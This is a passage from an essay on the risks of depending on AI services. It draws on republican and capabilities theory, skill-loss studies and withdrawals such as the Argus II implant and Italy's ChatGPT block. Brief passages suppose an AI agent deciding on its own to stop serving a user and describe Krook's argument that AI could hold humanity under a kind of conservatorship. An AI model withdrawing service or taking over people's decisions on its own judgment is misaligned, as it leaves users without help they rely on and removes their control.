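Pettit wants people to be free of another's will but doesn't require them to be self-sufficient, so he writes of "independency" rather than "independence". In earlier work that Qizilbash discusses, Pettit accepts many forms of interdependence as part of life and objects only to harmful ones. He worries that a disabled person who desperately needs one particular helper won't complain if the helper interferes in petty ways, and will do whatever it takes to placate the helper.

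Nussbaum goes further in accepting dependence. Qizilbash reports that she thinks everyone depends unequally on others at some stages of life, and some people do throughout. She therefore also asks whether carers reach the threshold. But she warns that talking about a person's need for care can hide the fact that he could live independently if public spaces were better designed. The same warning applies to the woman's letters from the tax office, because she would not need a company to read them to her if the office sent them in braille or as recordings. *A life of one's own* (De Wispelaere and Casassas, 2014) likewise treats republican freedom as a promising account of what disabled citizens are owed as a matter of justice.

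Wolff and de-Shalit interviewed people who know dependence at first hand, including welfare workers and welfare recipients in Israel and Britain, and showed them a card with fourteen functionings. Ten came from Nussbaum, and Wolff and de-Shalit added three of their own. The other was a dummy item, "complete independence", which meant doing exactly as one wishes without relying on anyone's help. They included it to catch people who agreed with everything. They also wanted to test their own assumptions, because strong support for the item, especially from people on benefits, would have challenged most research on social policy.

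Some interviewees rejected complete independence. Others thought independence was important but wanted to redefine it because, as one put it, "everyone is dependent to some extent". Many of them meant something closer to control over their own lives. A very small minority endorsed the item as worded, including a disabled young man and someone drawn to a Stoic or Buddhist ideal.

When the interviewees discussed control over one's environment, many, especially among the poor, called complete dependence on others a great disadvantage. Wolff and de-Shalit report that poor people often describe it as worse than extreme poverty, whether a person depends on the state, relatives or charity. A social worker thought fully dependent people were the worst off of all, particularly when they did not even know how to complain.

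The sample was small, and Wolff and de-Shalit claim no statistical significance. They chose interviewees for their special knowledge, not to represent the public, and the interviews were not about AI. Still, interviewees who saw nothing wrong with needing help objected strongly to depending on others for everything, which makes it hard to dismiss the worry about domination as a philosopher's wish for self-sufficiency.

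### What makes dependence acceptable

No single farmer has power over a city-dweller who cannot grow food, because she can buy from others. Having many suppliers protects her even if they all dislike her. Several reading apps would protect the blind woman in a similar way, provided that no single firm could stop them all. If they all ran on one company's AI model, that company would have a great deal of power over her, even though each app's owner had little.

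Farmers also need customers. An AI company needs its users as a group but is hardly affected if one leaves, so the need is mutual only when users can act together. Pettit (2001) describes how citizens can control a government without making its decisions. The government may fear how citizens would react, activists may speak for them, or rules may ensure that what harms citizens also harms those in government. Users might restrain a company in the same ways, for instance through a charity that campaigns for blind people, or because the company's managers rely on the service too. These methods work less well for a small group of users whose departure would cost the company little.

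Needing each other also matters to people because it lets them give. One of Wolff and de-Shalit's interviewees said, "Being human means not only to receive; one wants to give." Users who pay for a service or help improve it may find it easier to depend on than users who can only be grateful.

Sometimes there is no rival supplier. A village may have one doctor, and a town usually has one electricity network. In these cases, people rely mainly on rules that limit a supplier's reasons for refusing or disconnecting them, and on someone who will enforce those rules. Such rules can make even a monopoly tolerable, but how well they would protect AI users depends on the legal safeguards available.

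Being able to leave can also reduce a supplier's power. Kolodny, who objects to social inferiority rather than to domination as such, thinks inequalities of power are less objectionable if people can easily escape them, if they are brief, if they affect only a few parts of life, or if the people involved are otherwise equals. The blind woman can delete her app in seconds, but she escapes the supplier's power only if she can still read afterwards, with another service or without one.

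Nobody needs all four protections in every case. A café has no duty to serve a customer breakfast next year, but she can eat elsewhere. An electricity company may have no rivals, but it has to follow regulations. The hypothetical blind woman has one app, no influence over the company, no right to the service and no good alternative, so her dependence is much worse than her neighbours' ordinary dependence on farmers.

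On Pettit's definition, removing an option from someone's choice is interference, so a company that closed the service would be interfering with the woman who uses it. The company might object that it would only be stopping its help. If it had never built the service, she would have been unable to read her post, and nobody would have accused it of dominating her. But she may have organised her life around the service, by taking a job with paperwork or letting her braille lapse. That would give the company a power over her that it would lack if it had never offered the service.

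### Companies, governments and the AI system itself

The company that sells an AI app can close it, and the developer of the underlying model, the owner of the data centre or a government may also be able to stop the service. Kolodny thinks only individual human beings can make a person their inferior. Pettit holds that organisations can dominate people, and gives the example of lifeguards with unlimited power to decide who may swim. Since the supplier of an AI service is normally an organisation, Pettit's republican view covers these cases more directly.

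Pettit also holds that people have a power to interfere only if they know they have the means. On this view, a data centre owner who does not know that a reading service runs there does not dominate the service's users, but might still cut them off by accident. An assessor should therefore include the data centre when estimating the probability of loss, even if its owner is not listed among those who dominate the woman.

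In *Digital Domination*, Hamilton (2025) applies the republican view to algorithms that select advertisements and social media posts. He argues that the companies behind them can influence people at their own discretion, and that users have almost no way to hold them to account. He also discusses Jacob Sparks and Athmeya Jayaram's opposing argument that automation can reduce domination. They argue that an official may refuse a request because he is hungry or in a bad mood, whereas an algorithm has no will of its own and leaves less room for personal discretion. But they accept that an algorithm may pass on the will of its creators, so a bank's customers, for example, need to be able to challenge its decisions on loans.

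Their claim that algorithms have no will is less certain for AI agents. Pettit counts a system as an agent if it can reliably pursue a goal as circumstances change, guided by its representation of those circumstances. He does not discuss AI, but some AI agents seem to fit this description. If such a system could decide for itself to stop serving someone, and knew that it could, it might itself dominate her. This possibility matters most for futures with superintelligent suppliers. When an ordinary reading app refuses certain documents, whoever set the rule usually holds the power.

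### Questions to ask of an AI service

An assessor can begin by listing everyone who could end the service or cut it back. Raising the price beyond a user's means, or refusing to read certain kinds of document, may deprive her of the capability as effectively as closing the service. The assessor should then ask whether anything besides goodwill would stop each party from withdrawing the capability.

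She should then find out the reasons for which each party may withdraw the capability. A supplier that can withdraw the service for any reason has the most power over her. If it can do so only when she fails to pay or commits fraud, she largely controls whether she keeps the service, as Vasanti did with her SEWA loan. Vague grounds such as "inappropriate use" may give the supplier almost as much discretion as being able to withdraw for any reason. She can test this by asking whether she could criticise the supplier in public, or take it to court, without fear of losing the service.

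How much notice a user needs depends on what they would do with it. A month may be plenty for someone who can switch to another app, but much too short for someone who would have to relearn braille. The supplier can still end the service, but notice makes that power less threatening because it gives users time to find an alternative.

Lastly, the assessor should ask who can contest a decision, before whom, and whether the service continues in the meantime. Someone independent of the supplier should hear the complaint and be able to reverse the decision. If the supplier is based abroad, courts in the user's own country may find it hard to enforce her rights. She must also be able to complain in practice. A blind user who loses her only reading service may be unable to read the letter explaining why or the appeal form.

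## Testing what people can still do without the AI

If the company closes the service, the harm to the blind woman depends on her fallback, which is what she and the people around her can still do without the AI. An assessor can measure this by taking the AI away for a while and testing her again. The earlier calculation of how much a fallback adds to security assumed that it works nine times in ten, and this test could replace that assumption with a measured figure.

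A poor result can mean that a person has lost a skill or that she never learned it. Suppose the woman read braille at 90 words a minute before she had the app. If she still reads at 90 after five years, she has kept the skill. If she reads at 40, it has faded, though she could probably recover it faster than a beginner could learn it. A younger woman who grew up with the app might never have learned braille. To tell these cases apart, an assessor needs to know how the person did before she had the AI or, if she was still learning when she got it, how similar people did who learned without it.

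*Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (Fan, 2026) distinguishes what a person produces with the AI from the change in her unaided ability over a period of use. Her output with the AI can rise while her own ability stays the same or falls, so good work done with an AI is no evidence that she could do it well without one, and may even mislead. In *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development*, Wu, Belem and Fu (2026) gave people logic puzzles before, during and after a period when they could ask an AI for help. Those who had asked for help did worse once it was gone, and predictions based on their scores with the AI were too high.

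### School mathematics and a new programming library

*Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024; published in *PNAS* in 2025) reports a removal test with nearly a thousand pupils at a high school in Turkey. In each of four 90-minute sessions, a teacher reviewed a topic, the pupils worked through practice problems, and then they took an exam on similar problems with books and laptops closed. During practice, some classes had only their notes and textbook, others had a chatbot based on GPT-4, and a third group had a version instructed to give hints and withhold the answer.

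Pupils who used the plain chatbot scored 48% higher in practice than those with only books, but 17% lower in the exam. Those who used the hint-giving version scored 127% higher in practice and about the same in the exam. These percentages are relative to the scores of the pupils with only books, who averaged about 32 out of 100 in the exam. Those who had used the plain chatbot scored about 5 points less.

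The plain chatbot also made many mistakes, so the pupils might have done badly because it taught them the wrong methods, a possibility examined in an earlier version of the paper, *Generative AI Can Harm Learning*. The pupils' most common message was "What is the answer?", and the chatbot gave the correct answer only about half the time. Yet its errors of logic on a practice problem made little difference to how its users did on the matching exam problem. Bastani and colleagues conclude that the pupils mainly relied on the chatbot to do the work for them and so missed the practice. Those pupils did not think they had learned less, and users of the hint-giving version thought they had done better in the exam when they hadn't. An assessor therefore can't find out how well people would manage without the AI just by asking them.

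Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, found a similar effect in adults. They gave 52 programmers up to 35 minutes to complete two tasks using Trio, a library of ready-made code that none of them had used before. Half could use an AI assistant that could write the complete solution. Everyone then took a quiz on Trio without AI. The AI users averaged 50% and the others 67%, according to Anthropic, the AI company where Tamkin works. The gap was widest on questions about finding errors in code. The AI users had run into fewer errors during the tasks, so they had less practice fixing them.

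The AI did not save a significant amount of time on average, although every AI user finished both tasks and four of the 26 participants without AI did not. Shen and Tamkin watched the screen recordings and grouped most of the AI users by how they worked.

| How the programmers used the AI | Programmers | Average quiz score | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write code, then asked questions until they understood the code | 2 | 86% | 24 minutes |
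| Asked for code and explanations together | 3 | 68% | 24 minutes |
| Asked only about concepts | 7 | 65% | 22 minutes |
| Had it write all the code | 4 | 39% | 19.5 minutes |
| Began with questions, then had it write everything | 4 | 35% | 22 minutes |
| Repeatedly had it check and fix their code | 4 | 24% | 31 minutes |

The groups are very small, and the programmers chose their own way of working, so the more curious ones may simply have asked better questions. The quiz also came right after the tasks, whereas professionals learn a library over months. But the assistant was an ordinary chatbot, and Shen and Tamkin expect a larger loss with AI agents, which leave the user even less to do.

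They also had trouble stopping participants from using AI. In their first pilot, 35% of the people told to work without AI used it anyway, and about a quarter did so in the next pilot despite firmer instructions. They could confirm that nobody was cheating only after they moved to another platform and recorded screens. An assessor who only asks people to go without AI for a week may learn very little about what they can do without it.

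People in both experiments were still learning the skills being tested, so the shortfall is in what they failed to learn. The same may be happening more widely in programming. *Perceived Differences in Activity and Experience* (2026) surveyed software engineers, who reported learning fewer programming languages with AI, or learning them more superficially. They also reported getting better at designing software and directing AI agents, which are real skills but would be of little use without the agents.

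### Doctors with decades of practice

Researchers looking for the loss of a skill have to test people who already had it. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) studied 19 doctors at four centres in Poland. Each had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies, and they had practised for 27.6 years on average. In late 2021 the centres introduced an AI system that marks possible growths on the screen. They used it on some days and not on others, so the researchers could compare colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before its introduction with those done without AI in the three months after.

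The study used the adenoma detection rate, the share of patients in whom the doctor finds at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer. The rate without AI fell from 28.4% of 795 patients to 22.4% of 648, a drop of 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). In a country that performed 100,000 such examinations a year, a drop of that size would mean 6,000 more patients leaving with an undetected adenoma.

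But other things changed besides the doctors' skill. A suspended screening programme freed up appointments, and the centres examined 1,382 patients in the second period, almost twice as many as in the first. These patients were slightly younger, and adenomas are much less common in younger people. However, more of them were men, who have more adenomas. The fall remained when Budzyń and colleagues adjusted for age and sex, but they could not adjust for everything. The number of advanced adenomas found per patient did not change.

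The results on days with AI are also puzzling. In twenty earlier trials, AI raised the detection rate by about 8 points on average. In Poland, the rate with AI was 25.3%, higher than on days without it but below the 28.4% the same doctors achieved before they had any AI. Perhaps the doctors had become less attentive even when the AI was running. A heavier workload or different patients could also have lowered the rates both with and without AI, in which case AI would explain less of the fall.

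Even if the AI caused the drop in the detection rate, the doctors may have lost concentration rather than skill. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that people who rely on such a system become less motivated and less focused when it is off. A doctor who knew the AI was gone for good might soon start looking harder than one who expected it back the next day. Three months of alternating days with and without the AI can't show which explanation is right. A researcher would have to remove the system completely and see whether the detection rate recovered.

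Other evidence on colonoscopy is mixed. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, a prospective trial in Norway, followed endoscopists with different levels of experience. *Bridging the Precancerous Gap in Colorectal Cancer*, a review, calls the research inconsistent and cites a prospective trial, probably the Norwegian one, that found neither a gain nor a loss in skill. An editorial, *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, describes research by Okumura and colleagues as a reassuring sign that doctors learn from the AI. *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) reports that training with AI improved the quality of beginners' later colonoscopies, but the study included only six doctors. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, found no direct evidence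 that doctors lose skill after using AI except the Polish study. The Polish study is a reason to keep testing doctors without AI, but it is not enough to show that AI makes experienced doctors worse.

### Giving up too soon

In a removal test, unwillingness can also look like inability. Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, gave Americans a series of fraction problems, let some of them use GPT-5, and then removed it without warning for the last three problems. In the first experiment, the AI users solved 57% of those three problems and skipped 20%, while the others solved 74% and skipped 11%.

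That comparison was not quite fair, because Liu and colleagues had excluded anyone who solved fewer than three of the earlier problems, and a person who was bad at fractions could meet that threshold by copying from the AI. So they repeated the experiment with 667 people and used a short test without AI to decide whom to exclude. The gap shrank, with AI users solving 71% of the problems and the others 77%, and the difference in skipping was no longer statistically significant. The loss was greatest among the 61% of AI users who said they had mainly asked for answers, who solved 65% and skipped 13%. Those who had asked for hints solved 76%, about the same as the people who never had AI.

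A quarter of an hour is too short a time to forget how to subtract fractions, so the difference between the groups probably had other causes. The people without AI had just practised on eleven problems, and some of those who had used AI may have resented having to start working. The blind woman might also struggle, on the day her service ended, with a page of braille that she could read a month later. Assessors should therefore test people again after they have had time to adjust, although the later results will not always be better. Fan describes an experiment by Barcaui in which 120 students studied either with a chatbot or in the traditional way. In a surprise test 45 days later, the chatbot users scored eleven percentage points lower.

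### When AI left people more skilled

Some people do better without the AI after having used it. In an experiment by Contractor and Reyes, which Fan also describes, access to an assistant raised students' scores on a supervised test without AI by 0.27 standard deviations, and most of the gain remained a week later. The gain was largest among students who had asked the AI to explain concepts, while those who had it write text for them lost their gains when it was removed. Kumar and colleagues had 968 people practise responding to others with empathy while an AI judged their attempts and gave advice. They improved by 0.98 standard deviations, a very large effect.

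In the experiments where people kept or gained skill, they usually did the central part of the task themselves and used the AI for hints, explanations or criticism. Making help harder to get may also protect skill. Wu and colleagues varied how hard it was to get help from the AI, and people asked more often when it was easy. Those who did more of the reasoning themselves gained more ability.

But extra effort is not always useful. Fan reports a semester-long trial by Alsaiari and colleagues in which students got different kinds of AI feedback. Students who were told what to change had about three times the odds of revising their work as those who only got questions to reflect on. Beginners often didn't know what to do with the questions.

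These findings are stronger evidence when the researchers, rather than the participants, chose how people worked. Bastani, Kumar and Alsaiari and their colleagues randomly assigned people to different kinds of help or training, so their results are good evidence about design. In most of the other experiments, people could use the AI as they liked, and stronger students may be more likely to ask for explanations. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026), which follows 10,419 users of a programming contest site from 2018 to 2025, shows that the person matters. Signs of relying on AI during practice were associated with slower improvement among most users, but not among those who had qualified for elite competitions.

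A protective design might have the blind woman read the first lines of a braille letter herself and then check her reading. She would need to be able to switch it off, because a service that offered hints would be useless to her when the letter is from a hospital and she has ten minutes.

### How dependence weakens both parts of a capability

As Nussbaum points out, people may lose an internal capability they have no opportunity to use. Dependence on an AI can therefore weaken both parts of a combined capability. A person's own ability may fade because the AI does the work, and the outside support is a service that the company providing it can end. If the company does end it, she loses that support when she is least able to do without it.

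Nussbaum has in mind people whose society gives them no chance to use an ability, such as citizens who may not speak freely. The man who forwards his official letters to an AI agent still has that chance, at least at first, since he could open a letter and try to answer it himself. His ability fades because he doesn't. He may lose the chance later, for instance if the tax office accepts only replies in a format that AI agents produce. He would then be in the position Nussbaum describes, and couldn't maintain the skill even if he were determined to.

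The difference affects what a government may do. Nussbaum leaves adults to decide which capabilities to use, so she would presumably not make the man answer a letter a month to stay in practice. But she thinks a state may compel children to go to school, because they need an education to have capabilities as adults. By the same reasoning, a school could require pupils to learn to read, write and calculate without AI, even if they would all prefer not to, because a child can't sensibly choose never to acquire these skills.

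### How much the person must supply

None of this settles how much of a capability has to come from the person. Nussbaum lets a surrogate supply part of the internal capability of someone with a cognitive disability. This seems to conflict with her remark that people who are well nourished but have no power to plan their own health and nutrition "are being taken care of the way we take care of infants".

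The two are compatible, because the surrogate is only for people who can't develop enough capacity for choice on their own. Nussbaum wants them to have the same capabilities as everyone else, and a surrogate is the nearest they can get. Someone who can plan gains nothing comparable from having a surrogate do it, and he loses a part of his life that he could have led himself.

Years of dependence could make this distinction less clear. Suppose the man with the AI agent has forgotten so much that he can no longer understand an official letter, and is too old to learn again. He now needs a surrogate as much as someone born with a cognitive disability does, and it would be cruel to deny him one because he once had the ability. But a society that had let thousands of people reach this state could hardly count them as successes just because they all had good agents.

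The passage about infants also suggests that what a person has to contribute is a say in what happens to them. Nussbaum objects that the well-fed people lack this say, not that they didn't grow the food or work out the vitamins. A diabetic can leave every calculation to an AI-controlled insulin pump and still decide how strictly to control her blood sugar, what to eat at a wedding and whether to switch treatments. If the pump's maker decided all of this for her, she might be healthier, but she would be closer to an infant in how little say she had.

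A removal test can't detect this difference, since neither patient could calculate a dose. An assessor would do better to leave the AI running and see whether the person can direct it. With the man's consent, she could have the agent draft a reply that contradicts something he has said he wants, such as one accepting a repayment plan he can't afford. If he notices and objects, he is still making the decisions that matter, but if he approves the draft, the agent is in effect deciding for him, even if it usually decides well.

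Krook (2025) argues in *When Autonomy Breaks* that a whole population could end up in this condition even if the AI acted only in people's interests. Once an AI makes better decisions than people do, Krook expects them to hand over more and more choices. Their ability to think critically and decide would then decline. He compares the outcome to placing all of humanity under a conservatorship, in which a court appoints a guardian for a person who cannot manage their own affairs.

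The weakest part of Krook's argument is the assumption that every decision has a better answer that the AI could find. An AI may know far more than the diabetic about the effects of a glass of champagne, but it is partly up to her how much the wedding matters. People could hand over many calculations and still make such choices themselves. Krook also assumes that people who hand over decisions lose the ability to make them, and the experiments on mathematics and programming are only indirect evidence for that. Still, even a perfectly kind guardian leaves people without control, as Pettit's generous ruler does.

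### Whether the AI could be part of the person

Testing people by taking away their AI may be unfair. If an AI that is always with a woman is part of her mind, taking it away to test her thinking may be no better than taking away part of her leg to test her walking. The philosophers Andy Clark and David Chalmers defended a view of this kind in *The Extended Mind* (1998). They imagine Otto, who has Alzheimer's disease and writes everything he needs to remember in a notebook he always carries. When he wants to go to a museum, he looks up the address in the notebook. Clark and Chalmers argue that Otto believed the museum was at that address before he looked, just as someone with a good memory would have, and that his notebook is part of his mind.

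Clark and Chalmers point to four features of Otto's case. The table applies them to the blind woman's reading service, the man's agent, and an assistant that only stores what its user has told it.

| Otto and his notebook | Assistant that stores the user's own notes | Reading service | Agent that answers letters |
|---|---|---|---|
| He rarely acts without consulting it when it is relevant | Yes, if she uses it constantly | Yes, for printed text | Yes, for official letters |
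| The information is easy to get at | Yes, while the device works | Yes, while the service works | He can get at the replies but may not follow them |
| He accepts what it contains automatically | Usually | Often, though she may check an important letter | Yes, because he can't check |
| He consciously accepted the information in the past, which is why it is there | Yes | No | No |

Only the assistant with the user's own notes clearly resembles Otto's notebook. The reading service tells the woman things she never knew, so it is more like a sense organ than a memory. The man's agent acts in his place instead of telling him what he needs to know.

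Clark and Chalmers doubt that the last feature is necessary. Without that requirement, the man's agent would come close to qualifying as part of his mind, partly because he accepts whatever it writes. That is a strange reason to count it as part of him, because by Nussbaum's standard, a person who can question the agent has more practical reason than one who trusts it blindly.

Even if an AI counted as part of someone's mind, that would not make her capabilities any more secure. Otto's notebook may be part of his mind, but a thief can still steal it, just as a stroke can destroy an ordinary memory. Clark and Chalmers also require the notebook to be reliably available when Otto needs it. So a supplier can't argue that its service is secure because it is part of the user's mind, since the service must already be reliable to count as part of it.

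Clark and Chalmers suggest that interfering with someone's surroundings may sometimes be as morally serious as interfering with the person. If so, a company that deleted the only copy of Otto's notes would be doing something closer to injuring him than to ending a subscription. Testing him without the notes would still be worthwhile, with his agreement, because he needs to know what he could do if they were deleted.

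### When other people have the skill

Most people have no fallback of their own for most of what they depend on. A patient doesn't need to know medicine if she can reach a doctor. Similarly, the blind woman may be safe without braille if her library has enough people who can read to her. Her individual fallback is what she can do herself, and her collective fallback is what other people could do for her.

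Nussbaum insists that capabilities belong first to individual people and only derivatively to groups. So when an AI is withdrawn, it is not enough for a country to still have good doctors. Each patient has to be able to reach one in time, and the doctors have to be able to work without the AI. If all the doctors in a hospital use the same diagnostic system as their patients, the hospital is a fallback for that system only if its doctors can also diagnose without it.

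There must also be enough people who can still do the work. Suppose a country needs 1,000 doctors to perform its colonoscopies, and after some years of automation only 100 can still do them unaided. Without the AI, nine in ten patients will have to wait, however skilled those doctors are. If each doctor can train two beginners every three years, and the beginners can then teach as well, there will be 300 doctors after three years, 900 after six and 2,700 after nine. If only ten doctors were left, it would take about fifteen years to train enough. If none were left, people would have to relearn the skill from books and recordings.

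A society can therefore be in serious trouble long before its last expert retires. Whether a skill is effectively lost depends on how long people can wait for new experts to be trained. Six or nine years without enough programmers might be a heavy economic loss, whereas many patients would die before new surgeons qualified.

Not every unused skill needs a large reserve. Few people can navigate by the stars, and hardly anyone is worse off for it. A society needs to protect the skills that would keep people above the threshold if the AI were gone, but it can lose many others.

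### Signs that a society has lost a skill

Fan argues that education has been society's main way of recovering from technological change. When machines took over one kind of work, the next generation learned to do another. This depended on young people being able to learn, but they can now hand much of the harder thinking to AI too. In nearly half of the roughly 575,000 student conversations covered by an Anthropic report on its AI, the student gave an instruction and took the result with little further engagement. Young professionals may also get less practice, because AI does the simple work they used to learn from. Fan cites early evidence that firms that adopt AI hire fewer juniors.

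These are reasons for concern, not measurements of skill. Researchers who can see millions of conversations don't know what the users can do afterwards, and those who test people without AI have samples of about a thousand at most. Fan concludes that nobody can yet say whether AI is eroding or improving skills across a population.

The closest available evidence comes from educational websites with built-in tests. Fan describes a study by Rismanchian and colleagues of 3.2 million interactions with one such site. After ChatGPT was released, students spent less time on problems that AI could solve. They did worse on supervised tests of retention and better on unsupervised tests. Rismanchian worries that the same thing is happening in writing and science, according to FutureEd, an education think tank. The pattern in the data is what one would expect if students were using AI instead of learning,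 but other things also changed in those years, and the data cover only one site.

Better evidence would have to come from regularly testing a random sample of everyone who is supposed to have the skill, without AI. The average score would matter less than how scores differed by age. If doctors over fifty did well and newly qualified ones did badly, the country would have a good fallback today but a poor one in twenty years. The assessor would also want to know whether beginners still had somewhere to practise without AI, and how long they took on average to reach the required standard. A society would have lost the skill when too few people could pass the test to meet its most urgent needs, and those people could not train enough others in time.

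Hospitals could collect some of this evidence with little extra work. The Polish centres already had days when the AI was off, so they only needed to count what the doctors found on those days.

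## Learning from capabilities that were withdrawn

A removal test shows what people can do when a researcher takes the AI away for an hour or a day, but not whether a real supplier warns its users, what they find to use instead, or whether they ever get the capability back. Four withdrawals give some evidence on these questions. The maker of a retinal implant stopped supporting it, Italy's data regulator forced ChatGPT offline, OpenAI retired a model that some users regarded as a friend, and the robotaxi company Waymo lost its access to freeways.

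### A retinal implant without a maker

The Argus II gave limited sight to people blinded by retinitis pigmentosa, a genetic disease of the retina. A camera in a pair of glasses sent images to an implant in the eye, which produced a grid of 60 black and white points. The device was much simpler than the AI systems discussed so far, but its users depended on its maker, Second Sight, for repairs, spare parts and upgrades.

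Upworthy Science's *They received retinal implants to restore their vision* describes what two recipients could do with theirs. Jeroen Perk, a Dutch customs investigator, received his implant in 2013. He could make out street crossings, ski and practise archery, and he stopped relying on his guide dog. Ross Doerr, a retired disability rights lawyer in Maine, received his in 2019. His field of vision was the size of an index card held at arm's length, but he could see the outlines of Christmas trees.

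Second Sight began phasing out the Argus II in 2019. About 350 people had the implant. In March 2020 the company dismissed nearly 80% of its staff and announced that it would wind down. Doerr, who had been planning a trip to its headquarters for an upgrade, learned of the trouble only because a vision therapist there told him that her whole department was being laid off.

In *Your eyes will be discontinued*, Sandberg compares the case to the "bricking" of smart devices, which stop working once their maker no longer supports them. The Argus II usually failed more slowly, because an implant kept working until a part broke, but the user could then lose her sight suddenly. Science Friday quotes an investigation by Eliza Strickland and Mark Harris for IEEE Spectrum, in which Barbara Campbell recalls changing trains in a New York subway station when her implant, which she had used for four years,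 beeped and shut down. Any device can fail like this, but after 2020 Argus II users could no longer count on anyone to repair theirs.

That loss affected people whose implants still worked. Doerr mostly stopped using his, partly out of anger at the company and partly because he feared wearing it out. Wolff and de-Shalit would call this costly avoidance, because he gave up most of the use of his sight to avoid losing it.

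Perk dropped and broke an external part of his device in late 2020. Three months later he got the implant working again with parts he collected from surgeons and former users, and he now keeps several spares. Not every user could have done this, because it relied partly on other people having given up their devices. The blind woman with the reading app could not do the same, because her app depends on a model that runs on a company's computers, which spare phones would not replace.

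Some users ended up with problems they would not have had without the implant. Doerr's doctor wanted to use an MRI scan to investigate his attacks of vertigo but did not know whether the implant made this dangerous. Doerr spent months asking Second Sight but never got an answer. The doctor eventually found the cause without a scan, but Doerr still worries about ending up in an emergency room after a car accident.

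### Whether Second Sight ran out of money or interest

The company's finances were weak from the start. *Brain-computer interface commercialization* (Powell and Zhou, 2026) reports that the company hoped to reach 2,000 patients within five years of approval but had implanted only about 350 after nearly a decade. Those implants brought in roughly $32 million, compared with almost $300 million in investments and grants over two decades. Surgery and rehabilitation cost $350,000 per patient on top of the device.

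Second Sight had chosen a rare disease partly because American regulators ask for less evidence in such cases. It had to show that the implant was safe and probably beneficial, without the usual large trials. But the disease's rarity also left the company with few customers. Many capabilities that matter greatly to disabled people are commercially weak for the same reason.

Insolvency seems to be only part of the reason the Argus II was withdrawn. The company raised nearly $78 million in 2021 and had almost $70 million in cash at the end of that year, or about $200,000 for every person with an Argus II. According to Upworthy Science, it seems to have set aside little of this for them. It was developing Orion, an implant that bypasses the eye and connects directly to the brain. Fierce Biotech's *'Fantastic technology and a lousy company'* likewise attributes the end of the Argus II first to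 the financial crisis and later to a change of plans.

In Second Sight's defence, it had no revenue in 2020 or 2021, and investors had presumably paid for a new product, not the upkeep of an old one. Even so, it had enough money to tell Doerr's doctor about MRI scans. A lack of money explains why support collapsed in 2020, but by the end of 2021 the users' main problem was that the company had no obligation to spend money on them.

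### Italy's four weeks without ChatGPT

On 20 March 2023, a data breach at ChatGPT exposed users' conversations and subscribers' payment details. Ten days later the Garante, Italy's data protection authority, ordered OpenAI to stop processing the data of people in Italy. The Garante also objected that OpenAI had no legal basis for collecting masses of personal data to train its models. The order took effect immediately, according to the news agency AGI (*"Raccolta illecita di dati", dal Garante stop a ChatGPT*, 2023), and OpenAI responded by blocking users in Italy.

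The regulator's *Provvedimento dell'11 aprile 2023* (Garante, 2023) listed nine measures for restoring the service, seven of them due by 30 April. OpenAI had to publish a notice explaining how it used people's data, let them object to that use, and let them correct or delete false information about themselves. It also had to ask users' ages and turn away minors. None of the nine measures dealt with people who had come to rely on ChatGPT. OpenAI complied, and the service returned on 28 April (Chan, 2023, *ChatGPT is back in Italy after OpenAI met regulators' privacy demands*).

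Because the block was sudden and affected only one country, economists could compare Italian programmers with those in neighbouring countries, using public records from GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. Kreitmeir and Raschky (2023), in *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology*, reported that Italian programmers' output fell by around 50% in the first two business days of the block and then recovered.

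The figure is much less dramatic than it sounds because it covers only software releases, the finished versions that programmers publish for others to install. On a typical day, 2.4% of the users in the sample published one, and the block lowered this share by 1.2 percentage points. The fall appeared only among users who named an employer or other organisation on their profile. The study found no significant change in these users' other activity or in any activity by the remaining users.

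A year later the same economists replaced the paper with a larger one. *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2024) covers more than 36,000 GitHub users in Italy, Austria, France and Spain for four working days before the block and four after it. They found no overall effect on output, although Italians closed about a third fewer issues, which are reports of bugs or requests for changes. Less experienced users, who had joined GitHub in 2017 or later, became about 10% more likely to produce something on the first two working days without ChatGPT. Project owners also accepted more of their proposed changes.

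Kreitmeir and Raschky suggest that ChatGPT had been giving beginners faulty code that took them a long time to correct. They cite an experiment in which 52% of ChatGPT's answers to programming questions were wrong and people overlooked the errors 39% of the time. ChatGPT may also have distracted them. On either explanation, losing access to ChatGPT did not make these programmers less capable. That was plausible in early 2023, but today's models write far better code, so the result is weak evidence of how a block would affect programmers now.

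In *Beyond Code*, Bonabi, Bana and colleagues (2025) reached nearly the opposite conclusion about beginners. They compared 88,022 users in Italy, France and Portugal over sixteen weeks: eight before the block, four during it and four after. Italian users' output fell by 6.4% during the block. It fell by 15.2% among the newest quarter of users, while more experienced users showed no significant change. Italians also took up 8.4% fewer new programming languages, though the evidence for that is weaker.

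Bonabi and colleagues attribute the disagreement partly to the earlier study's short window, since four days may be too few to show how software projects develop. But this can't be the whole explanation, because their own estimate for the first week of the block, which includes the same four working days, is already a fall of about 8%. The two teams also defined beginners differently and compared Italy with different countries. Kreitmeir and Raschky write that programmers could still access the rival chatbots Claude and Bard, whereas Bonabi and colleagues give later European launch dates for both.

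Programmers could still use GitHub Copilot, an AI tool that completes code, during the block, but Bonabi and colleagues found no sign that many people switched to it. Output fell by similar amounts in programming languages that Copilot supported and in those it did not. Google searches for virtual private networks, which can hide a user's location, jumped after the block, so some people probably kept using ChatGPT.

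It is unclear whether the beginners fully recovered. Bonabi and colleagues write that the beginners' output had not fully recovered four weeks after ChatGPT came back, but they also report that no group's output by then differed significantly from its level before the block. Overall output had returned to normal.

Neither team knew which programmers had been using ChatGPT. This matters more for judging dependence than the disagreement about beginners, because an average can hide a severe loss for a minority. If a tenth of Italian programmers relied on ChatGPT and the block affected nobody else, an average fall of 6.4% would mean that those programmers lost 64% of their output. ChatGPT was also only four months old when the regulator acted, so hardly anyone had had time to forget how to work without it.

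*The impact of generative AI on information processing* (2025) found that the block also made financial forecasts less accurate and widened the gap between the prices at which investors could buy and sell shares. These harms were modest, and the people affected could still do their jobs.

### Losing one particular model

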